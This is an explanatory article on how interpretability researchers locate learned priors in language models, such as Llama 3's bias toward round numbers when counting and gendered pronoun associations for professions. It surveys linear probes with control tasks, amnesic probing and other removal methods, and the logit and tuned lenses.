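# Locating a learned prior in a language model with linear probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching

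## What a learned prior is and what it means to locate one

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Training makes some continuations more probable than others, and these probabilities affect the model's answers even on tasks where they should make no difference. For example, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues found in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) that Meta's Llama 3 tends to answer with a multiple of ten when asked to count a row of identical letters. A learned prior is a tendency like this, acquired in training, to favour some answers before or despite the evidence in the prompt. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, try to locate a prior by finding which layers and internal features of the model carry it.

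The behavioural finding goes back to *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a simple fixed procedure can solve, and found that the models did better when the correct answer was probable text. For example, GPT-4 counted 30 letters correctly but answered 30 when there were 29. Large counts are harder than small ones, and large numbers are also rarer in text, so the experimenters had to separate the two explanations. They gave the models 30 lists of every length from 1 to 100 and estimated each number's frequency from a billion words of web text. GPT-4's accuracy at counting characters had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the number's frequency and 0.76 with its size. A further test compared numbers at least twice as common as their neighbours with those neighbours, one or two places away on either side, which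 keeps the average size equal. Accuracy was still much higher on the common numbers.

The same pattern appears with words. Rot-13 is a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of rot-13 messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was improbable. In one case, the correct decoding ended in "a bridge of their owl", but GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl".

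Later models still make such errors, but fewer of them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem in steps before it answers, ranged from 47% on the least probable outputs of a shift cipher to 92% on the most probable. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) measured how far 205 models can count identical items. Where they could determine a limit, it was 627 items or fewer, with a median of 50. Past the limit, some wrong answers miss the true count by a constant amount, often exactly a hundred, which looks like an error in carrying the number. Others are wild guesses that cluster on round values whatever the true count is, and only these look like the effect of a prior.

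### The distribution that remains without the evidence

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect with Bayes' rule. The probability of an output given an input is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output), that is, to how well the output fits the input, times how probable the output is in general. For a choice between two answers A and B, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log( P(A | input) / P(B | input) ) = log( P(input | A) / P(input | B) ) + log( P(A) / P(B) )

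The middle term is the evidence and the last term is the prior. In a deterministic task, the evidence should outweigh the prior by an infinite margin, because a row of 29 letters is impossible if the answer is 30. But a network only estimates the evidence term, so its estimate is finite and a strong prior can outweigh it. If the prior matched the frequency of numbers in text, and 30 were twice as common as 29, then 30 would start with an advantage of log 2, about 0.7. A model whose internal count could not separate 29 from 30 would answer 30.

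The equation describes behaviour. McCoy and colleagues explicitly do not claim that a model computes a likelihood and a prior and then combines them. A network's answers could fit the equation even if no single component holds the prior, which matters for any attempt to locate it.

The equation suggests measuring a learned prior by withholding the deciding evidence and recording the model's distribution over answers. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking Llama 3 to guess the answer before the prompt showed the coded text. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) used a less direct method with GPT-4, running 100 chains in which each round's prediction supplied the data for the next. Such chains eventually produce samples from the model's prior if the model learns from its prompt as a Bayesian reasoner would. Asking for a guess does not require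 that assumption.

Either way, the result depends on the question. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random number and computed the exact probability of every integer in the range. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, gave multiples of ten between 0.92 and 1.12 times their share under a uniform choice (excluding the ends of the range). After instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, the figure fell to between 0.00 and 0.12. Tuned models therefore rarely give round numbers when asked for a random one, but the Llama 3 that favours round numbers in counting is also a tuned model. A model probably has no single ranking of numbers that serves every task, so a prompt meant to expose the prior for counting has to resemble a counting prompt.

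A learned prior also differs from one stated in the prompt. The learned prior is stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards, while the stated prior is part of the evidence in the prompt. If a user writes that a coin lands heads 20% of the time, a model that used this information would shift its probabilities to match. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) reports that every model tested initially favoured heads, and that models without instruction tuning kept giving heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever bias the prompt stated.

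Many priors are learned associations between a cue and an attribute. For example, the word "nurse" makes "she" more probable than "he". *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that the pronouns GPT-4, GPT-4o, PaLM 2 and Gemini chose for occupations correlated with the gender distribution of those occupations in the United States. The association helps a model predict the next word because it reflects this distribution, but it is wrong when the text is about a particular nurse who is a man.

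### Tokens, layers and logits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token occupies a position. At every position the network keeps a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, called the residual stream. It starts as a learned code for the token. The network then goes through its layers in order (the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 32), and each layer reads the vector and adds to it:

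vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention moves information between positions. In models that generate text, it can draw only on the current position and earlier ones. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Since layers only add, the final vector is the sum of the token's code and every layer's contribution. A later layer cannot delete what an earlier one added, but it can add a vector that cancels it. A model's activation at a given layer and position is the numbers it computes there for a given input.

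To predict the next token, the model rescales the final vector at the last position and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, called a logit. Exponentiating the logits and dividing by their total turns them into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a rival, and it is zero when the two are equally probable. Because the total cancels out, the difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. When each answer is a single token, this is the left-hand side of the equation above. Researchers prefer the logit difference to the raw probability of one answer because it stays the same when both logits rise or fall by the same amount.

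The measure also varies widely with wording. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) uses 17 sentence templates with a slot for a profession and compares the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the continuation. It also checks the templates by filling the slot with "woman", which settles the gender by definition. "She" was then between 2.5 and 45.1 times as probable as "he", depending on the template, which is a logit difference of about 0.9 to 3.8. A comparison between two professions, or between two layers, is therefore only meaningful when the rest of the sentence stays the same.

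### Two senses of "where it forms"

Asking where a prior forms can mean asking where the network converts a cue into a preference for an answer during a single forward pass, the run through the layers that produces a prediction. The cue enters as an input token, and the preference appears in the output as a logit difference. Linear probes, the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, ablation and activation patching all address this question.

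Locating a prior can also concern training. Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that developers save during training, can show when the association appeared. Ansari's result, for example, shows that the avoidance of round numbers appears with instruction tuning, but not which layers are involved. *Rewriting History* (2025) studies the training data. It swaps stereotypical pronouns for the opposite ones in documents that mention a profession for which the model shows a gender bias, and tests how pronouns near a profession in the data affect the bias.

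An association can appear late in training and still occupy an early layer, so locating it in training does not locate it in the network, or vice versa. Its location in the network can also change as training proceeds. In *The Birth of Bias*, van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022) followed a small recurrent network, an older type, through its training on English Wikipedia. The representation of gender went through distinct phases and became increasingly concentrated in the input embeddings, the codes the network assigns to words before further processing. *Represented but misread* (2026) combines the two questions by exchanging internal states between training checkpoints at chosen layers and positions.

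Both questions also need a standard for "formed". In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) could read a target variable from the activations of all six model sizes in a family after 1,000 training steps. But in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint, pushing the activation along the same direction had no more effect than a random push. The variable formed almost at once if being readable is enough, but mostly had not formed by the end of training if it must also have a causal effect. A single push at a single layer is a weak test of causal effect, so the second conclusion may be too severe.

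### Four claims about a layer

Suppose that a researcher reports having found the gender association of "nurse" at layer 15. The report could mean any of the following:

- Decodable: a separate reader can extract the association from the activation at layer 15.
- Sufficient: inserting that activation into a run on another prompt produces the behaviour, here a shift towards "she".
- Necessary: removing the association from the activation stops the behaviour.
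- Causal use: the model relies on the association at layer 15 when it processes an ordinary, unaltered input.

People who ask where a prior sits usually want to know about its causal use, which no experiment measures directly. A decoding result shows what a reader outside the network can do with an activation. As Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decodability is Not Causality*, the reader's accuracy may show only decodability. Tests of sufficiency and necessity change the model's computation, so their results describe altered runs. An inserted activation may drive the output by a route that plays no part in normal processing, and a removal may do damage beyond its target. Drawing conclusions about ordinary runs from these results therefore requires a further argument.

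Two prompts illustrate the difference between an association that can be decoded from a model's activations and one that the model uses. After both "The nurse went home because" and "The nurse took off his coat because", the model chooses between "he" and "she". Attention looks only backwards, so the activation at "nurse" is the same in both prompts, and a linear probe that reads "female" there in the first must also read "female" in the second. But in the second prompt, the model can choose the pronoun by copying the gender of "his". The probe's reading is the same whether or not the model also uses the association between "nurse" and "female", so a researcher can test this by neutralising the female component at "nurse" and measuring the logit difference between "he" and "she". If the difference does not change, the model did not use the association for the pronoun in that run. If the answer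 remains "he" but the difference grows, the association was favouring "she", though not strongly enough to change the answer.

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports a similar pattern in real networks. In models that take images as well as text, the internal signal for a nurse leans female at the middle layers and collapses in the late layers before the output. The base model shows the same pattern with a milder collapse, so instruction tuning cannot be the whole cause. The collapse suggests that the association between nurses and women does not reach the answer, but only an intervention at the middle layers could rule out some effect along the way.

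A direction can also be sufficient to change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, even if ordinary variation along that direction has little effect. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, extracted a direction in activation space that represents a user's expertise. Adding it to the activations made a model's answers harder to read, and in a hiring task it raised the hiring rate of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 from 49.6% to 74.6%. Without this intervention, changing the user's stated gender or race shifted the activations along the direction but left the reading level of the answers largely unchanged. One explanation is that the intervention may shift the activations much more than a word like "woman" does. The evidence that gender and race shift the activations at all is also thin, since the caption to the plotted results reports no significant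 differences for either.

Experiments on counting show that a model can use a readable quantity at one layer and position but not at another. In six models with public weights, Dai and Fan could read the running count at the last token of the prompt at every depth they probed. Setting this readable count to other values left the answer unchanged at essentially every site. Copying the entire final-layer state from another prompt did transfer the first token of that prompt's answer, even when they reset the readable count afterwards. But when they shifted the count at middle layers across the positions of the counted items, the answer changed in three of the six models. In those three, the answer depends on the readable count at the items but not at the last token.

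## Linear probes: finding the layers where an association can be read

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a frozen model's activations. Training one probe per layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. Researchers use this curve to choose which layers to search for an association, and sometimes conclude from it alone where the association is located.

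### Building a probe

Suppose researchers want to find where a model encodes its association between professions and genders. They write prompts that each mention a profession, and label each prompt "female" or "male" according to the pronoun the model prefers after a neutral sentence. They pick a token position, such as the profession itself or the last token of the prompt, and record the activation there after every layer. For each layer, they fit a classifier on some of the prompts and measure its accuracy on the rest.

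With two labels, the usual probe is a logistic regression:

P(female | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length, w · h is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels. For example, if an activation has only three numbers, training might produce w = (0.2, 1.5, −0.4) and b = −1. If the activation at "nurse" is (0.5, 2.0, −1.0), the score is 0.1 + 3.0 + 0.4 − 1 = 2.5, which gives "female" a probability of 0.92. If the activation at "mechanic" is (0.6, −1.0, 0.5), the score is −2.58 and the probability is 0.07. The weights define a direction in activation space, and the prediction depends only on how far the activation lies along it. A probe that correctly labels 34 of 40 held-out prompts from one layer's activations has an accuracy of 85% at that layer.

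Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers. When there are more numbers than training prompts, a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even random ones, so only accuracy on held-out prompts is informative. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (Braun, 2026) applied this recipe to TinySwallow-1.5B, a small Japanese model with 28 layers and 1,536 numbers per activation. Each property had 56 pairs of prompts that differed only in that property, such as whether the situation calls for honorific speech. Braun used the activation at the last token of the prompt, trained on 70% of the data and averaged accuracy over five random splits. Accuracy for honorifics reached 96% at layer 15. With so few test prompts, a difference of a few points between neighbouring layers means little.

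### Reading the curve

A probe's starting accuracy depends on the token position. At the word "nurse", a probe may succeed immediately because the token's embedding already identifies the word. If the last token is the same in every prompt, its activation before the first layer is also the same, so accuracy there starts at chance. It first rises at the layer where attention brings in information about the profession.

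*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) traced this kind of movement in Pythia-1B. "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can be followed by "any", but if the sentence starts with "The", the next word has to be "some". The information about "No" moves to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers and to "landed" in the later ones. A researcher who probed only at "landed" would see probe accuracy rise only in the later layers and might conclude that the model handles negation late.

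Probe accuracy can rise from one layer to the next even though the network gains no information about the prompt. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so a layer's activations at all positions together cannot contain more information about the input than the previous layer's did. This is the data-processing inequality, which *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) uses to question whether probing can show what a layer encodes. A later layer can, however, make the information easier to extract. Suppose the property is whether two numbers in the activation have the same sign. The two numbers determine the property, but no linear probe can read it from them. If a later layer writes their product into a third entry, the probe's accuracy rises to 100%.

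The peak is therefore the layer where a linear probe can most easily read the association. The model may have computed the association earlier, because the residual stream carries earlier contributions forward, and a probe at layer 20 may be reading what layer 5 wrote. The peak may come late because other components interfere less there. The peak also doesn't show where the model uses the association, since a later component may read a direction that has been available for many layers. A decline after the peak may mean that later layers have cancelled the association, changed it into a form that a linear probe cannot read, or already turned it into a preference for "she".

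A flat accuracy curve is also weak evidence that the model lacks the information. Probes at the last token scored 48% and 38%, where chance is 50%, on two of Braun's properties: the identity of an unstated subject and the distinction between in-group and out-group. Yet the model's preferred continuation changed with the scenario on 77% and 79% of items. Braun concludes that the model computes these contrasts while generating the answer. The information may instead be stored at an earlier token and retrieved later through attention. For indirect refusal, probe accuracy was 95%, but the preference changed on only 43% of items. Braun attributes this to the test items, which confound politeness with the length of the continuation.

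### Memorising the association from the labels

A probe for a learned association has a particular weakness because its training labels contain the association. If the activation identifies the word "nurse", the probe can learn the link to "female" from the labels, even if the model has not made that link.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this kind of memorisation. They probed ELMo, an older recurrent language model, for parts of speech. In addition to the real task, they built a control task that assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. The model cannot represent these tags, so a probe can only succeed by identifying words and memorising their tags. They defined a measure called selectivity:

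selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Because of its extra capacity, the network also often labelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. The linear probe made this mistake less often. These results are a good reason to prefer linear probes, although the 71.2% score on the control task's random tags shows that they memorise too.

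Selectivity can reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4). The higher accuracy therefore may not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe benefits from words being easier to identify in the first layer, which is closer to the input. Differences of a point or less, which often decide where a curve peaks, could have the same cause.

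*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that the control task is unlike the real one. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on context, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is pure memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. Memorising many separate words increases this count. The objection to the control task is weaker for learned associations, because the label "female" for "nurse" is also fixed for each word. The real and control tasks then have the same structure, and the danger of memorisation is greater.

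Keeping the test words out of the training set prevents a probe from scoring well by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang note that accuracy on a control task cannot exceed the share of test tokens whose words also occur in training, plus chance on the others. With no shared words, a memorising probe falls to chance. Suppose a dataset places each of 60 professions in 20 sentence templates, giving 1,200 prompts. A random split of the prompts puts "nurse" in both the training and the test set, and a probe that has memorised 60 labels can score 100%. If the researchers instead hold out 15 professions, including "nurse", with all their sentences, the probe can classify "nurse" better than chance only by using something it shares with other professions that the model treats as female.

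The same principle applies when a probe predicts the model's answer, such as a count or a decoded word. Each answer may produce its own pattern in the activation, and the probe can learn to recognise these patterns one by one. The test set should therefore contain only answers absent from the training set. The probes in the Llama 3 study of word and number priors failed when tested this way.

An untrained network gives another baseline. It has learned no association, so anything a probe reads from it must come from the words themselves and the probe's labels. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word codes through a recurrent network with random weights, and a linear probe on the result identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, almost as well as on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was much lower, at 20.6 compared with 31.4 for the second layer, which suggests that the probe relied more on word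 identity in the untrained network. This baseline kept ELMo's trained word codes, so it only tests what the later layers add. A baseline for gender needs random word codes as well, because trained ones can already contain much of a learned association.

Researchers still use control tasks, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy. They adapt the random labels to test for the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in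 the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Format cues

A control with random labels does not reveal when a probe is reading some other property correlated with the true labels, because randomising the labels breaks that correlation too. For example, in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether Qwen3-14B, a 40-layer model, has distinct internal states for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction is inference to the best explanation). As is common, they took each type from a different benchmark, using 250 questions from each, and probed the last token of the prompt. Accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to 100% at layer 32. A permutation test, which compares the result with those for shuffled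 labels, found it highly significant.

But every deductive question came from one benchmark, every inductive question from another and every abductive question from a third. A probe for reasoning type is therefore also a probe for the benchmark, and its accuracy at each layer is the same for both. The benchmarks differ in subject and vocabulary, and the abductive questions offer two options where the others offer four. The gradual rise in accuracy would also occur if attention were carrying information about the format to the end of the prompt, so it doesn't show that the model is working out what type of reasoning to apply.

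Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation is entirely due to format. Their main evidence is that accuracy fell to about 33.5% (chance is 33.3%) after they removed everything in the activations that they could predict linearly from the source, the number of options and the length of the response. This drop is partly built into the method, because source and reasoning type coincide, so removing the source also removes any genuine signal of reasoning type. They acknowledge that the method may be too severe, and they did not try removing only the number of options and the response length. They also pushed activations from one type towards another, which corrected 40.0% of previously wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random pushes (p = 0.286), but this test used at most 15 questions. The experiment does show that 100% accuracy in this design cannot distinguish reasoning from format.

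The same confound would arise in a study of gender if the sentences about nurses came from hospital stories and those about mechanics from repair manuals. Placing every profession in the same set of sentences is the best protection. Researchers can also train the probe on some wordings and test it on others, for example on "The nurse went home because" and then on "Because it was late, the nurse". If accuracy collapses, the probe had relied on the wording. Shuffling the words of the test prompts should make a property that depends on sentence structure, such as which person a pronoun refers to, unreadable. A probe that still succeeds on the shuffled prompts is probably relying on vocabulary.

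### Removing what the probe reads

Controls can show that the association is decodable, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed the information that the probe reads and measured the change in the model's behaviour. To remove one direction w from an activation h, they subtract the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

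In the example above, w · h is 3.5 at "nurse" and w · w is 2.45, so h′ is h minus about 1.43 times w, or (0.21, −0.14, −0.43). After removal, w · h′ is zero for "nurse" and every other word, so the probe's score is −1 for every prompt and carries no information.

Other directions may still carry the association, so the procedure, called iterative nullspace projection, trains a new probe on the altered activations, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear probe does more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. One control removes the same number of random directions to measure the damage that any removal would do. A second control gives the correct labels back to the model and retrains the later part of the network to test whether the missing property explains the damage.

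Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT, an early transformer that predicts a word from the text on both sides. In the experiment below, the word was visible in the input, and BERT predicted it correctly 94% of the time before any removal.

| Property | Linear probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
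| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% from always guessing the majority label, but removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six is too few to estimate a correlation well. When the experimenters hid the word from BERT, as in its training, removing phrase boundaries lowered its score by about 1 point, so they may matter slightly there.

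The drop in accuracy also varies by type of word. With the word hidden, removing part-of-speech information lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, the prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "a" to "final". An average over many words can therefore conceal a large effect on a few, so a study of gender should measure the effect on pronouns directly.

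The method can also test whether the best layer for a probe is the layer that matters. Elazar and colleagues removed the 12-class part of speech from one layer at a time. When the word was visible, a probe could read the property with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, but removal did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, where it caused a 41-point drop. When the word was hidden, a probe could read the property accurately only towards the last layers, but removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, so choosing layers by probe accuracy would have missed layer 3.

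Later layers can also recover removed information. When the word was visible, removing the property at any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points. The procedure deletes only linearly readable information, so later layers can rebuild the property from what remains. The model may therefore still use the property even if removing it at an early layer leaves the answer unchanged.

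### Are the removals complete and selective?

Iterative removal can delete most of an activation. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations to eliminate grammatical relations. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties. For two of them, grammatical relations and the 45-class part of speech, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property, so iterative removal gave no evidence that BERT used either.

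They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. For grammatical relations, each method removed 41 directions, and word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1% to 79.5% with mean projection and to 86.8% with LEACE. Removing 41 random directions left it at about 94%. BERT's predictions do depend on the property, but removing it lowers accuracy by 7 to 15 points, not by the more than 80 that the iterative method had suggested.

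Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both ways in which such an edit can fail. Completeness is how thoroughly it changes the target property. Selectivity here is how little it changes other properties, which is a different quantity from Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. They estimated both with validation probes, separate probes trained on other data, and combined them into a single score:

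reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so it is low if either is low. Doing nothing would be perfectly selective but entirely incomplete, so its reliability would be zero.

The test case was subject-verb agreement in BERT. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the target property is the number of "boy", which determines whether the verb is "locks" or "lock". The other property is the number of "keys". In the last layer, iterative removal had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78, for a reliability of 0.46. AlterRep, which uses the same probes but pushes the activation to the opposite side, from singular to plural, scored 1.00, 0.72 and 0.83. No method was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear edits did best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, which suggests BERT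 may encode number less linearly in its earlier layers. If so, a linear probe's curve understates what those layers contain.

Removal may score so badly partly because it produces activations that no sentence could produce. Any version of "the boy", for example, is either singular or plural. The validation probes were not trained on such activations, so some of the low completeness may reflect the probes' errors, as Canby and colleagues acknowledge. The problem may be milder for gender, because a model associates some professions about equally with men and women. Even so, replacing "female" with "male" at "nurse" is probably easier to interpret than deleting gender.

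Canby and colleagues ran their main experiments on BERT, but *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies similar scores to Llama 3 8B and the small Pythia-70M. The paper reports perfect completeness for its own editing method, and higher reliability than AlterRep and two gradient-based methods on nearly all the tasks tested.

### The case for probes

Linear probes take little compute because each is a small regression on stored activations. Researchers can fit them at every layer and many positions without running the model again. If a probe succeeds on unseen words and new sentences, and clearly beats the same probe on an untrained network, this shows that the activation contains a linear code for the association. A failed probe doesn't rule the association out, since the code may be nonlinear or at another position.

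The directions that probes find often also affect the model's predictions, at least when the task depends on the property. Arora and colleagues compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks, such as choosing between "he" and "she", in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. For each pair of sentences, they replaced the component of one sentence's activation along the direction with the other sentence's component, and measured how far the prediction moved towards the other sentence's answer. In the largest model, probe directions multiplied the odds of that answer by about 30 on average, while random directions had almost no effect.

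Only distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to change the model's output, had a larger effect than probes. But it could also make the model produce arbitrary words, such as "dog" in place of "he" and "give" in place of "she". After subtracting each method's effect on arbitrary words, probes had the largest remaining effect in every model of 160 million parameters or more. These tasks favour probes because the model has to use the property to get the correct answer, which need not be true of a learned prior.

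Probes are therefore most useful for narrowing the search. Tiwari and colleagues intervened at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B partly because earlier work had found probes for the model's true-or-false answer most accurate around layer 21. They then had to test which features behind the probe changed the answer. Researchers can also run the same probe on successive checkpoints to see when an association becomes readable. The layer that matters may be far from the one where probe accuracy peaks, as in BERT, so it is safer to keep every layer with accuracy clearly above baseline as a candidate, along with a few other layers for comparison.

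## The logit lens: a study of word and number priors in Llama 3

The logit lens applies a model's output matrix to an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. Researchers can then follow an answer's score from layer to layer. The method uses weights that the model already has, whereas a linear probe learns its weights from a researcher's labels and so can pick up an association that the model does not have. Zhang and colleagues used the logit lens to look for the layers of Llama 3 that carry its priors over words and numbers, and then tried to reduce the effect of those priors.

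### Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

Because layers only add to the residual stream, the final logits depend on the activation h at any given layer plus everything that later layers add to it. If W is the output matrix and "norm" is the rescaling that comes before it, then:

final logits = W × norm(h + later contributions)

The logit lens leaves out the later contributions:

lens logits = W × norm(h)

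For a choice between two tokens, the lens is a linear probe with fixed weights. The difference between the lens logits of "she" and "he" is (row of W for "she" − row of W for "he") · norm(h). If this difference is 0.4 after layer 12 and 2.1 after the last layer, the layers after layer 12 added most of the preference for "she".

The lens detects only information that is already expressed as a preference for the next token. In "The nurse went home because", the token after "nurse" is "went", so a female component at "nurse" may not raise the score of "she" there. *PatchLens* (2026) notes that information a model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token, and that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks highest at layer 10. Like a probe, the lens can show that information is decodable but not whether the model uses it.

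### Layers that use a different code

The output matrix is trained to read the final layer, but earlier layers may represent the same information along different directions. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but fails on several later models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, for example, its top prediction at more than half the layers was often the input token rather than a plausible next token.

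The lens also favours some tokens whatever the text is. Belrose and colleagues compared its average prediction over many texts with the average final output, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the divergence between the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, was 0.0068 bits.

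Their correction, the tuned lens, first translates the activation into the final layer's code:

tuned lens logits = W × norm(Ah + b)

In the tuned lens, each layer has its own matrix A and constant vector b. Training adjusts them to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final output, so it needs no labels. The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better. To test whether it relies on the same directions as the model, Belrose and colleagues neutralised directions at layer 18 of Pythia 410M. The effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89.

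The logit lens and the tuned lens can give opposite results about a learned prior. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to four models, including Llama 3 8B, as they continued passages from Wikipedia. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, compared with 33% at the last. Llama 3 showed a similar trend. Gupta and colleagues conclude that early layers produce predictions based on frequency and later layers refine them. With the logit lens, however, most of the top predictions in early layers were tokens outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early layers.

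The tuned lens has the opposite weakness. If an activation contained nothing useful about the next token, the best translation would ignore it and use b to reproduce the average frequencies of tokens. Frequent tokens would then rank first because of the lens, not the activation. Gupta and colleagues tested for a related bias by training a lens in which "the" had a thousandth of its usual weight. "The" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers, which makes a training artefact less likely, at least for that word. They also found that the tuned lens's average predictions match those of the final layer, but this is weak evidence because the lens was trained to match them.

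### Three tasks with a strong prior

Zhang and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters on three tasks:

- Counting: the prompt shows a row of identical letters and asks how many there are.
- Shift cipher: the prompt shows a word with every letter moved along the alphabet by a fixed number of places, and asks for the original.
- Acronyms: the prompt asks for the first letters of a list of words. For example, "clotted outcast maestro parrots outlast subzero ennoble" gives "COMPOSE".

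In the counting task, the model was accurate at some common lengths, such as multiples of ten, but scored 0% at most other lengths. It never gave most numbers as an answer, although the questions covered every length from 1 to 100 equally. In the other two tasks, it did better when the answer was a common word.

One cipher error shows how late in an answer the prior can take effect. The coded word "jogjefm" decodes to "infidel". Llama 3 wrote the seven decoded letters correctly, one per line, but then gave the answer as "infield". The correct letters were already in its context, so it only had to join them. The first token of "infidel" is "inf", but the model produced the more probable "in".

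### Comparing each layer with the prior

To measure the prior for the cipher task, Zhang and colleagues took seven-letter English words that Llama 3 splits into two tokens. They used a prompt very similar to the real cipher prompt, but had the model guess the answer before it had seen the coded text. Nothing in the prompt reveals that the answer is an English word. They recorded the logit of each word's first token at the position where the model answers. These logits rank the possible answers by their prior probability.

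They then gave the model the real questions and applied the logit lens at every layer, again at the answer position. This produced a second ranking of the same tokens for each question and layer. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of tokens and d is the difference between a token's two ranks. If four tokens rank 1, 2, 3, 4 in the prior and 2, 1, 3, 4 at a layer, the sum of d² is 2 and ρ is 0.8. A dataset of 10,000 words gives 10,000 correlations per layer. For each of the 32 layers, Zhang and colleagues plotted the percentage of questions with a positive correlation at p < 0.05, and did the same for the other two tasks.

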